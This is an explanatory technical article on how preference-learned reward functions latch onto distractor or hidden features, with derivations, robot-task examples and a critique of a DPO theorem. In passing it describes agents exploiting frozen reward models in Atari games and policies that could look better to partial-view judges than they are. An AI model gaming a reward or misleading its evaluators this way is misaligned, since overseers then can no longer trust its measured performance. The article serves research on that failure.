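# How irrelevant inputs and hidden state mislead learned reward functions

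## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what it means to learn the wrong one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a number after each action and adjusting its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in one line. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the function, but people can tell a good performance from a bad one by watching. One solution is to show people pairs of performances, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their answers.

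A function fitted in this way is a statistical estimate, so it may predict people's choices very well, even on comparisons held out from the fitting, and still rely on the wrong inputs. Some inputs correlate with good performance without contributing to it, while some factors that do contribute are hidden from the fitted function or from the person judging. Here, the *true reward* is the function that determines which behaviour is actually better, and the *learned reward* is the fitted function.

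### From comparisons to behaviour

Take a robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. It is one of the simulated tasks that Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used to study the problem. At each step the simulator describes the scene as a list of numbers, the state, and the arm makes a movement, the action. One whole attempt, the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end, is a trajectory. A reward function $r$ gives a number to each state and action, and the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is their sum:

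$$r(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a)$$

The link between these sums and a judge's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that the judge prefers trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$ is

$$P(B \succ A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

Suppose each attempt has three steps. In attempt $B$ the spoon arrives with the food on it, and a candidate reward function gives the steps 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 3. In attempt $A$ the food falls off at the end, and the steps get 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. The model predicts that the judge will choose $B$ with probability $e^3/(e^2+e^3)$, or about 0.73. If the totals were 4 for $B$ and 1 for $A$, the probability would be about 0.95. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that Elo ratings in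 chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely each is to win.

Fitting means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The candidate is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the reward model. For every recorded pair in which the judge preferred $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$, it assigns that choice some probability, and the product over all pairs is the likelihood:

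$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\prod_{(i,j)}\frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{r_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

If the judge chose $B$ above, the pair contributes a factor of 0.73, and if the judge chose $A$, a factor of 0.27. Training raises the product of these factors, in practice by minimizing its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, still uses this loss to fit its reward to annotators' choices between pairs of drives.

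The formula uses only differences between sums, so comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding 10 to the reward at every step in the example changes the sums to 33 and 32 but leaves the probability at 0.73. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized their learned rewards to a mean of zero before using them. They also assumed a 10% chance that a judge answered at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better.

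The last stage uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of the true one, to train a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward and trained the policy at the same time, with contractors comparing new one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour as the policy changed. Tien and colleagues first collected all their comparisons, up to 52,326, then fitted the reward once and trained a policy on it for a million steps. They simulated the human judgments with a program that computed the true reward of both trajectories and preferred the higher, so they could later grade the policy by the same true reward.

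### Causal, distractor and hidden inputs

Tien and colleagues draw the situation as two causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which quantities influence others. In one graph, arrows run from a set of causal features, $x$, to the true reward of each trajectory, and from the two rewards to the judge's label. Noise and bias in the judgement, $\eta$, also influence the label. The distractor features, $z$, have no arrow into the reward, but they may still correlate with $x$, because something else influences both or because of how the data was collected. The reward model receives both $x$ and $z$, and the likelihood does not indicate which features are causal.

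The other graph adds hidden features $u$, which have an arrow into the true reward but are not inputs to the reward model.

In the feeding task, the true reward is a weighted sum. It falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth and as the arm makes larger movements, depends on how much food is in the mouth and on the floor, and includes a score for the patient's comfort, which reflects, for instance, how hard the robot presses. The quantities in that sum are causal. The angles of the robot's seven joints and the position of the patient's head are distractors. Head position matters only through the distance from spoon to mouth, which the reward model receives separately. The researchers label 21 of the 40 numbers in the full input as distractors. If a designer leaves the food counts out of the input, they become hidden features, because the judge still cares about spilt food but the reward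 model receives no measure of it.

Features don't divide into causal ones and distractors as neatly as the diagrams suggest. Tien and colleagues label the spoon's absolute position a distractor, but their formula for the comfort score takes the spoon's current and previous positions as inputs. They also warn that a feature may be causal in one context and not in another, and that a model may combine the right features in the wrong way.

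A made-up example shows how a distractor can do harm. Suppose that in every recorded pair, the better attempt delivers one more unit of food and also has the robot's elbow bent one unit more. A reward that counts only food and a reward that counts only elbow bend would each predict the judge's choice with probability 0.73. They therefore have the same likelihood, and they will have the same accuracy on any comparisons held out from the same recordings. But a policy trained on the elbow reward will bend the elbow whether or not there is food on the spoon. Relying on correlates of an outcome instead of its causes is called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning.

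A feature can be hidden from the reward model or from the judge, and the two cases need different repairs. In the graph by Tien and colleagues, the judge's label reflects $u$ but the reward model does not receive it. Adding $u$ to the model's input lets the model use the information already in the labels. In the second case, the judge does not see what happened. A person who watches the feeding on a camera that leaves out the floor will approve of attempts that spill, so the labels will be wrong about spilling, and adding the food count to the reward model's input would not correct them. Christiano and colleagues met a mild version of this problem because their standard robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces in the joints, which a person cannot see in a video. They removed the penalty from the tasks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses judges with partial views, including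 the incentive they create for a policy to look better than it is.

### The early cases

The idea that extra inputs can make a learner worse came into this literature from imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions without a reward function. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light is on. This rule predicts the expert's braking almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light comes on as a result of braking. They produced the effect deliberately by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also reproduced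 an earlier driving result in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better but had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the network without it.

Reports of learned rewards failing were isolated in those years. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Agents did not keep exploiting the reward model in this way when new labels arrived during training.

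The case closest to causal confusion involves a robot that collects rubbish. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) taught it with three comparisons, in which time spent on the white part of the floor was highly correlated with the preferred behaviour but was not the reason for the preference. A standard learned reward put heavy weight on collecting rubbish and a small positive weight on standing on white floor. The policy trained on that reward picked up 2.6 pieces on average, while a policy that hedged across many candidate rewards picked up 8.4. The researchers suspected that policy training had got stuck, with the robot idling on the white floor for its small steady reward. If they were right, the learned reward would have given diligent collecting a higher score than idling, and the reinforcement learning caused a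 good part of the failure.

### Reward misidentification

That ambiguity is what a definition has to remove. Tien and colleagues speak of *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons and yet yields poor behaviour, by the true reward, once a policy optimizes it. Low held-out error comes first because it excludes the dull explanations, such as too little data or a network too small for the task. Two further checks follow. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy trained on the learned reward $\hat r$, $\pi^*$ for a policy trained on the true reward $r$, and $J$ for the average total reward that a policy collects. Misidentification requires

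$$J_r(\hat\pi) < J_r(\pi^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) > J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)$$

The left-hand inequality means that the new policy does badly by the true reward, in practice by a wide margin. This alone does not show whether the fault lies in the learned reward function or in the training. Reinforcement learning is unreliable and can produce a poor policy even from a good reward function, because training stopped too early or settled on mediocre behavior.

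The inequality on the right shows that the fault is in the learned reward rather than in the training of the policy. If training had failed, $\hat\pi$ would have left learned reward uncollected, and we would expect the good policy to score higher on the learned reward too. When the bad policy scores higher instead, the optimizer has already done better at its assigned task than good behaviour would have. A stronger optimizer starting from the good policy could increase the learned reward by moving away from it. The reward function ranks the two policies wrongly regardless of how they were produced. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen rewards come close to meeting this test, since they scored an agent's later, worse play above its earlier play, though nobody traced the error to particular inputs.

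A learned reward can also rank the policy trained on it below the policy trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues found this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using a reward fitted to their largest set of comparisons. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 1,237 by the true reward, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. It also scored lower by the learned reward, at 191 against 816, and they attributed the failure to the reinforcement learning. On robot feeding and several other tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored lower by the true reward but higher by the learned one.

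A reward can rank the good policy higher and still be flawed, because a third policy that the optimizer never found might score higher than both. The check also requires a policy known to be good. Researchers who wrote the true reward can train one, but someone with only human comparisons has to find a substitute, such as an expert's demonstrations, and knows less about how good it is.

### Goal misgeneralization

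An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, but mostly ignored the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties.

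Goal misgeneralization and reward misidentification differ in the score that the bad behaviour receives. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin correctly gets zero, so the fault is in the policy, and more varied training under the same reward can fix it. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. A misidentified reward gives the bad behaviour a high score, so more training under it makes the policy better at the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization also shows up when the environment changes between training and use. A misidentified reward can cause failures without such a change, because optimizing it can lead the policy into situations that the comparisons never covered. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit the reward and the data on which it is later used.

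Goal misgeneralization and reward misidentification both start from a proxy that agreed with the real goal in the training data, and the boundary between them depends on what counts as feedback. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system that receives correct feedback. The comparisons behind a misidentified reward may all be correct, so a system trained on them end to end could fit both terms. Tien and colleagues distinguish the two by the reward that trains the policy, which is the true reward in goal misgeneralization and an incorrect estimate in reward misidentification.

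## What the mathematics predicts for correlated, noisy and missing inputs

A reward model with two inputs is enough to show when fitting puts weight on a distractor. The example below is made up.

### One cause and one distractor

Let the true reward $c$ of an attempt at feeding be the amount of food that reaches the mouth, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The distractor $z$ is the bend of the robot's elbow, which also has variance 1 and has correlation $\rho$ with $c$. The reward model receives $z$ exactly but receives only a noisy reading of $c$, $x=c+e$, where the error $e$ is independent of everything else and has variance $s$. A perfect sensor has $s=0$. As $s$ grows, the reading carries less and less information about $c$, until $c$ is effectively a hidden feature.

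Suppose for the moment that the judge reports $c$ as a score, and that a researcher fits the reward $w_x x+w_z z$ by least squares. At the best weights, the remaining error is uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

$$(1+s)\,w_x+\rho\, w_z=1,\qquad \rho\, w_x+w_z=\rho$$

Their solution is

$$w_x=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s-\rho^2},\qquad w_z=\frac{\rho s}{1+s-\rho^2}$$

The weight on the distractor, elbow bend, has $s$ as a factor. If the sensor is perfect, this weight is zero at any correlation with the food short of exactly 1, because elbow bend adds nothing to a direct measurement. If the sensor is noisy, elbow bend acts as a second reading of the food, and the best estimate combines the two.

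The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.8. Its accuracy columns show how often the learned reward picks the better of two attempts, assuming all quantities are Gaussian. The last column keeps the fitted weights but changes the correlation to −0.8.

| Noise variance $s$ | Weight on reading of $c$ | Weight on $z$ | Accuracy | Accuracy if refitted without $z$ | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
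| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 87% | 85% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 83% | 75% | 36% |
| $c$ fully hidden | 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 50% | 20% |

As the data grows, the fit approaches these weights, so the distractor's weight goes to zero with a perfect sensor but to 0.59 when the noise variance is 1. Deleting elbow bend from the inputs protects against a reversal but lowers accuracy on the original distribution from 83% to 75%, so a researcher who chooses between the two models by held-out accuracy will keep the distractor.

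The same pattern holds for comparisons. Subtracting one attempt's inputs from another's doubles every variance, including that of the noise, and leaves the weights unchanged. Replacing scores with Bradley-Terry choices changes the overall scale of the weights. For Gaussian inputs, it doesn't change their ratio, $w_z/w_x=\rho s/(1-\rho^2)$, because the probability of each choice depends on $x$ and $z$ only through the least-squares estimate of $c$. At $s=1$ the ratio is 2.2, so the learned reward gives more weight to the elbow than to the food sensor.

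The effect of noise depends on where it enters. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to elbow bend, they add noise to the labels without altering the two equations, so they do not create a weight on $z$. If the judge relies on the same faulty sensor as the reward model, the labels follow $x$, and the fit gives $x$ a weight of 1 and $z$ a weight of 0. The learned reward still reproduces the judge's errors about the food.

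Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a version of this problem for text. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length, while the simulated preference equals twice the quality plus noise. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measure of quality. Least squares gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response by one unit raises the learned reward by 0.53 without improving the content. Fokoué attributes this weight to the common cause, which makes length and quality correlate. The noise in the quality measure is also necessary, because with an exact measure the weight on length would be zero.

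Fokoué's remedy is double machine learning, which removes whatever length can predict from both the quality measure and the preference, then relates the two remainders. The reported weight on length falls to about zero. In a linear problem like this one, however, the procedure gives the quality measure the same weight as ordinary least squares does with both inputs, by a theorem of Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh. The procedure does not estimate a weight for length, so the zero seems to come from leaving length out of the final reward. This makes padding useless but has the drawback that the table shows for deleting $z$.

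In another of Fokoué's simulations, the outcome depends on two quantities, $U$ and $Z$, but the predictor receives only a noisy reading of each. In a second environment, the reading of $Z$ changes sign. The squared error there is about 18 times the training error, however large the training sample. Giving the predictor the hidden cause $Z$ itself as an additional input reduces that ratio to 1.06.

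### A perfect sensor is not always enough

The zero in the table's first row also depends on the reward model having the right form. Suppose extra food is worth nothing once the patient is full, so the true reward levels off, but the model is linear in $c$. If elbow bend levels off at the same point, it will improve the linear fit and get some weight, even though the sensor is perfect. A flexible neural network can learn the curve given enough data, and elbow bend then no longer improves the fit.

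Penalizing large weights has a similar effect. Researchers often add $\lambda(w_x^2+w_z^2)$ to the loss to keep a fit stable. With a perfect sensor, the distractor's weight then becomes $\lambda\rho/((1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2)$. For $\rho=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are 0.81 on food and 0.14 on the elbow, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. The effect disappears with more data only if the researcher reduces the penalty relative to the rest of the loss.

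Then there is sampling error. Let the sensor be perfect and the model correct, but let the judge's scores contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ attempts, the estimated weight on $z$ is centred on zero, with a variance of approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_z)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}$$

The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ comes from inverting the correlation matrix of the two inputs. It is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 at 0.99. With 100 attempts and $\sigma=1$, the typical error in the distractor's weight is 0.10 if the inputs are uncorrelated, 0.17 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.71 at 0.99. Reducing this error to 0.05 takes 400 attempts if the inputs are uncorrelated, about 1,100 at 0.8 and about 20,000 at 0.99. The same factor applies approximately to learning from comparisons, as long as the judge's choices remain uncertain.

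Testing on held-out data from the same source does little to reveal this error. When food and elbow bend almost always move together, the data determines the sum of their weights well but the split between them poorly. If one weight is overestimated, the other is underestimated, and the two errors nearly cancel in every prediction. The average loss of accuracy on new attempts from the same source is about $2\sigma^2/n$ for any correlation below 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, as in the recordings where every extra unit of food came with an extra unit of elbow bend, no number of attempts can determine the split.

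### A theorem about distractor weights

In the example, distractor weights persist because of noise, missing causes and models of the wrong form. A recent theorem appears to require none of these. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. When DPO's scaling constant is 1 and its starting weights are zero, its loss is the same as the loss for fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry model, so the theorem also applies to reward models.

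Let $d$ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one, and let $\theta$ be the weights. The loss over an unlimited supply of comparisons is

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\theta^\top d)\right],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\sigma(\theta^\top d)\right)d\right]$$

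When the weights are all zero, $\sigma$ equals one half and the gradient is $-\tfrac12\mu$, where $\mu=\mathbb{E}[d]$ is the average difference between winners and losers. So if winners have more elbow bend on average, the first training step raises the weight on elbow bend.

To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace the curve $\sigma(t)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac{t}{4}$. The error of this approximation is below 0.02 while the difference in scores is at most 1, and below 0.12 while it is at most 2. They call the range of small differences the local regime. Writing $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[dd^\top]$ for the second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of differences, the gradient becomes

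$$\nabla L(\theta)\approx-\tfrac12\mu+\tfrac14\Sigma\theta$$

It vanishes when $\Sigma\theta=2\mu$. Separating the causal features from the distractors gives a pair of equations:

$$\Sigma_{cc}\theta_c+\Sigma_{cz}\theta_z=2\mu_c,\qquad \Sigma_{zc}\theta_c+\Sigma_{zz}\theta_z=2\mu_z$$

Solving the right-hand equation for $\theta_z$ in terms of $\theta_c$, and substituting into the left-hand one, gives the weights on the distractors:

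$$\theta_z=2\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{\left(I+\Sigma_{zc}S^{-1}\Sigma_{cz}\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\right)\mu_z}_{\text{mean bias}}-\underbrace{\Sigma_{zc}S^{-1}\mu_c}_{\text{correlation leakage}}\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $S=\Sigma_{cc}-\Sigma_{cz}\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\Sigma_{zc}$ is what remains of the variation in the causal features once the distractors have accounted for all they can. With a single cause and a single distractor, the formula simplifies to

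$$\theta_z=\frac{2\left(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_z-\Sigma_{cz}\,\mu_c\right)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{zz}-\Sigma_{cz}^2}$$

The mean-bias term is nonzero when the distractor's average value differs between winners and losers. The leakage term is nonzero when the distractor correlates with a cause and winners have more of that cause. Theorem 4.1 states that if either $\mu_z$ or $\Sigma_{zc}$ is nonzero, $\theta_z$ is "generically" nonzero. The theorem assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

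The leakage term has a minus sign, so if winners and losers had equal elbow bend on average, but elbow bend and food rose together, the learned weight on elbow bend would be negative. A positive weight has to come from the mean-bias term.

### What "generically" leaves out

The ordinary model of comparisons makes the two terms cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that this can happen, but treat it as a coincidence that almost no dataset will produce. They define "generically" in a footnote as outside a set of measure zero.

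To see why, list each pair in random order as A and B. Let $\Delta$ be the features of A minus those of B, and let $y$ be 1 if the judge prefers A and −1 otherwise. Then $d=y\Delta$, and the sign drops out of $dd^\top$. The matrix $\Sigma$ therefore does not depend on the labels, while $\mu$ is the average of $y\Delta$ and does depend on them. Suppose now that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with true weights $w=(w_c,0)$, so that elbow bend plays no part in the choice. The average label for a given pair is

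$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Delta]=2\sigma(w^\top\Delta)-1$$

If $\Delta$ is Gaussian with mean zero, a standard identity called Stein's lemma turns the average of $y\Delta$ into a multiple of $\Sigma w$:

$$\mu=k\,\Sigma w,\qquad k=2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma'(w^\top\Delta)\right]$$

Putting this into $\Sigma\theta=2\mu$ gives $\theta=2kw$. The learned weights are a scaled-down copy of the true ones, and the distractor's weight is exactly zero.

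If the differences in food and elbow bend each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the true weight on food is 1, then $k$ is about 0.41. On average, winners have 0.41 more food and 0.33 more elbow bend than losers, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. The mean-bias term adds about 1.84 to the weight on the elbow and the leakage term subtracts about 1.84. The two cancel, so the learned weight is 0 on the elbow, and it is 0.83 on food.

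The cancellation depends less on the Gaussian assumption than this derivation suggests. Without the straight-line approximation, the true weights minimize the loss for any distribution of inputs, because no other probabilities predict the judge's choices better than the true ones. When differences in true reward are small, as the local regime requires, $2\sigma(t)-1$ is close to $t/2$, so $\mu$ is close to $\tfrac12\Sigma w$ for any distribution and the two terms cancel to a first approximation. The theorem's approximation is therefore most accurate in the regime where its conclusion fails for a correct Bradley-Terry judge.

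A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model on the causal features ties $\mu$ to $\Sigma$, so the measure-zero argument, which assumes that the two can vary independently, does not apply. Similarly, a point placed at random in a square almost never lands on the diagonal, but every point does if its coordinates are always set equal.

When the sensor is noisy, the theorem agrees with the two-input example. The noise raises $\Sigma_{cc}$ from 1 to $1+s$ but leaves the average differences in the ratio of 1 to $\rho$. The numerator in the formula for $\theta_z$ is then proportional to $(1+s)\rho-\rho = \rho s$, which is zero when there is no noise ($s=0$).

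The cancellation also limits what we can conclude about AI systems from the theorem. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write that their results suggest training on human preferences makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even without misspecified preference data and in the limit of infinite data. The linear setting provides a counterexample when the cause is measured perfectly and the judge correctly follows the Bradley-Terry model. Real reward models seldom have a perfect measure of quality, so many may still behave as Thornley and colleagues predict, but the reason would be the lack of that measure or the wrong form of the model.

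### How the experiments avoid the cancellation

Moya and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data, which they generated in several ways shown in the appendices. In some experiments they drew the differences between winners and losers directly from a Gaussian distribution with a nonzero mean $\mu$. No judge labels those pairs, so $\mu$ can be set independently of $\Sigma$. In one such experiment, both the causal features and the distractors have small nonzero means. According to the appendix, this makes the distractors leak into the solution.

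In another setting, BT_full, all features are independent and the simulated judge's choices depend on both the causal features and the distractors. Preferences in the main linear dataset, as described, also depend on the full difference in features, although the main text assumes that the true weights on distractors are zero. A model that gives weight to the distractors in these settings has learned the judge's actual rule.

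The closest test of the cancelling case is BT_causal, in which the features are Gaussian, the distractors correlate with the causes, and the judge uses only the causes. Moya and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons for 15,000 steps, with 30 random seeds. The size of the distractor weights overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted down but was still above it at the end. They attribute the gap to training that had left the local regime.

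Slow convergence could produce the same pattern. In the two-input example with a correlation of 0.8, the approximate gradient gives the elbow's weight during training as

$$\theta_z(t)=k\left(e^{-0.05t}-e^{-0.45t}\right)$$

where $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weight climbs to 0.28 at $t=5.5$, when the weight on food is 0.48, then declines over a much longer period and is still 0.03 at $t=50$. Training quickly learns that food and elbow bend together go with winning, and only slowly learns which of them matters. A researcher who stops early will therefore keep some distractor weight even where the final weight is zero. On this point the theorem's account of the first training step holds up better than its account of the end point.

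Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the cancellation. Its settings list a correlation of 0.75, labels that depend only on the causal features, and up to 50,000 training comparisons. After Moya and colleagues reversed the sign of the distractors, accuracy levelled off just below chance. If the distractors were only Gaussian variables correlated with the causes, their weight would have approached zero and the reversal would have done little harm. The experiment also capped the overall size of the weights, which pushes some weight onto distractors. But in the version with one cause and one distractor, the cap cannot make the distractor's weight larger than 0.75 times the causal weight, so accuracy would stay above chance. The distractors probably carried information about the labels that the causes did not, as they would if the program had generated them from the labels. The appendix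 does not specify how the program generated them.

Moya and colleagues also study reward learning with five items and three kinds of strict comparison. Whenever the second causal feature differs between two items, the distractor differs by the same amount. The true weights on these two features are 0.1 and 0, but the comparisons determine only their sum, and ordinary training from zero would give each 0.05. This is the elbow example with a correlation of 1, so the persistent distractor weight they report is expected. Theorem 4.1 does not cover this case because it excludes features that are exact combinations of others.

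### The error that more data does not remove

Whatever gives a distractor its weight, the consequences depend on where the reward is used. Let $P$ be the distribution of training comparisons and $Q$ the distribution in later use. Moya and colleagues measure performance by $J_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log\sigma(\theta^\top d)]$, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the correct choice under $Q$. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights fitted to $n$ comparisons from $P$, $\theta_P$ for the weights that unlimited data from $P$ would give, and $\theta_Q$ for the best weights under $Q$. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

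$$J_Q(\theta_Q)-J_Q(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q)-J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_P)-J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The estimation part shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a remainder due to any penalty on the weights. The proof assumes bounded features and weights, small score differences, and enough variation in the training data along every direction that matters under $Q$. The shift part does not depend on $n$, so collecting more comparisons from $P$ does not change it.

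If the causal features keep the same average difference between winners and losers, the change in performance from $P$ to $Q$ is approximately

$$J_Q(\theta_P)-J_P(\theta_P)\approx\tfrac12\,\theta_z^\top\left(\mu_z^{Q}-\mu_z^{P}\right)$$

To this approximation, putting weight on a distractor does no harm as long as the distractor's average difference stays the same. If that difference disappears, the model loses the distractor's average contribution, and individual judgments become noisier because the distractor still varies. If the difference reverses, the model loses twice that contribution.

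The split is valid for any fit. The shift part is zero when the cause is measured perfectly, the model is correct and the judge follows Bradley-Terry, because $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ then both equal the true weights. When the shift part is positive, data from elsewhere can reduce it, including the ties that Moya and colleagues propose adding to the training set.

Not all of the shift part is due to reliance on the distractor, since $\theta_Q$ may use the distractor too. In the two-input example with a noise variance of 1, the fitted reward has a squared error of 1.65 after the correlation reverses. A reward that uses only the food sensor has an error of 0.50. The best reward for the reversed world gives elbow bend a negative weight and has an error of 0.26. Ignoring elbow bend would remove 1.15 of the 1.38 gap between the fitted and best rewards. The other 0.24 is the advantage of knowing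 the new correlation (figures are rounded).

### Why a small weight can matter after optimization

$J_Q$ measures how well a reward predicts choices between given options. Once a policy optimizes the reward and leaves the recorded range, the important quantity is the distractor's weight multiplied by the range over which the policy can move the distractor.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the learned reward for a feeding attempt is the units of food delivered plus 0.1 times the total swing of the elbow. In the recordings, food ranges from 0 to 10 units and swing from 0 to 5. Swing can change the difference in reward between two attempts by at most 0.5, so the learned reward correctly ranks any two attempts that differ by at least one unit of food. It will make almost no errors on held-out comparisons from the same recordings.

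A policy that feeds the patient perfectly, with a swing of 5, receives a learned reward of 10.5. If the robot can reach a total swing of 200 by only swinging its arm, a policy that does so receives 20 and delivers no food. This bad policy receives more learned reward than the perfect one whenever its swing exceeds 105, even though the weight on swing is only a tenth of the weight on food.

For a linear reward, the bad policy wins when

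$$|w_z|\times(\text{gain in }z)>|w_c|\times(\text{loss in }c)$$

A distractor with a wide range does harm only if pursuing it competes with the true task. If the robot could swing its elbow without delivering less food, it would do both, and the true reward would be unaffected. The same would be true if swinging the elbow were the only way to deliver food. A distractor that cannot go far beyond its recorded values, such as a joint angle with a mechanical stop, can do only limited damage at any one step. But rewards accumulate over a trajectory, so a small bonus at each step can add up to a large total.

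Sampling error becomes more serious for the same reason. An estimated distractor weight may average zero over many datasets, but each policy is trained on a single estimate. Optimization pushes the distractor up or down depending on the sign of that estimate, and the resulting losses of true reward do not cancel. With a correlation of 0.99 and 100 attempts, the typical error in the weight was 0.71, far more than the 0.1 in this example.

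Fresh comparisons help if they include the policy's new behaviour. A judge who sees an attempt with a swing of 200 and no food will prefer almost any attempt that delivers some food, and the resulting labels contradict the learned reward. This may partly explain why the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues stopped exploiting their reward models when new labels kept arriving. Keeping the policy close to its starting behaviour, as DPO does to an adjustable degree, limits the range of inputs the policy produces but does not correct the wrong weight.

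## Simulated robots: adding and removing irrelevant inputs

In a simulator, researchers can choose the true reward, give the reward model every input it depends on, and then add or remove other inputs to see what changes. Tien and colleagues did this with several robot tasks. A program labelled the comparisons without error, and the reward model received exact measurements, so neither labelling mistakes nor sensor noise could explain a failure.

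### The tasks and the comparisons

In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. The true reward falls with the distance to the target and with the size of the torques in the joints:

$$r=-\lVert \text{fingertip}-\text{target}\rVert-\lVert \text{torques}\rVert^2$$

The reward model receives 13 numbers. Five are causal: the two torques and the three components of the vector from the target to the fingertip. The other eight are distractors: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the target's coordinates, and the angular velocities of the two links. The joint angles and the target's coordinates carry information about the reward because together they determine where the fingertip is relative to the target. Like the head position in Feeding, they count as distractors because that vector is already an input. The angular velocities do not appear in the reward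 formula.

Feeding is the spoon task described earlier. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm has to scratch a particular spot on a person's arm, which means touching the spot, moving the tool between contacts and not pressing too hard. The task has 42 inputs. The 23 distractors include the robot's joint angles and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist.

Tien and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and replaced a fraction of its actions with random ones to get attempts of varying quality. They used six fractions from 0 to 1. In the largest test, they recorded 324 attempts and compared each one with every other, which gives $324\times323/2=52{,}326$ pairs.

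That number makes the dataset sound bigger than it is. Because the program always prefers the attempt with the higher true reward, its labels amount to a single ranking of 324 attempts, and the 323 comparisons between neighbours would determine all the rest. Many of the comparisons are also easy because they pair attempts with different amounts of randomness. If each of the six fractions supplied 54 attempts, about 84% of the pairs would be of this kind.

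The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Tien and colleagues then ran a million steps of reinforcement learning on the learned reward and, for comparison, another million on the true reward. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

### Three ways to look inside a learned reward

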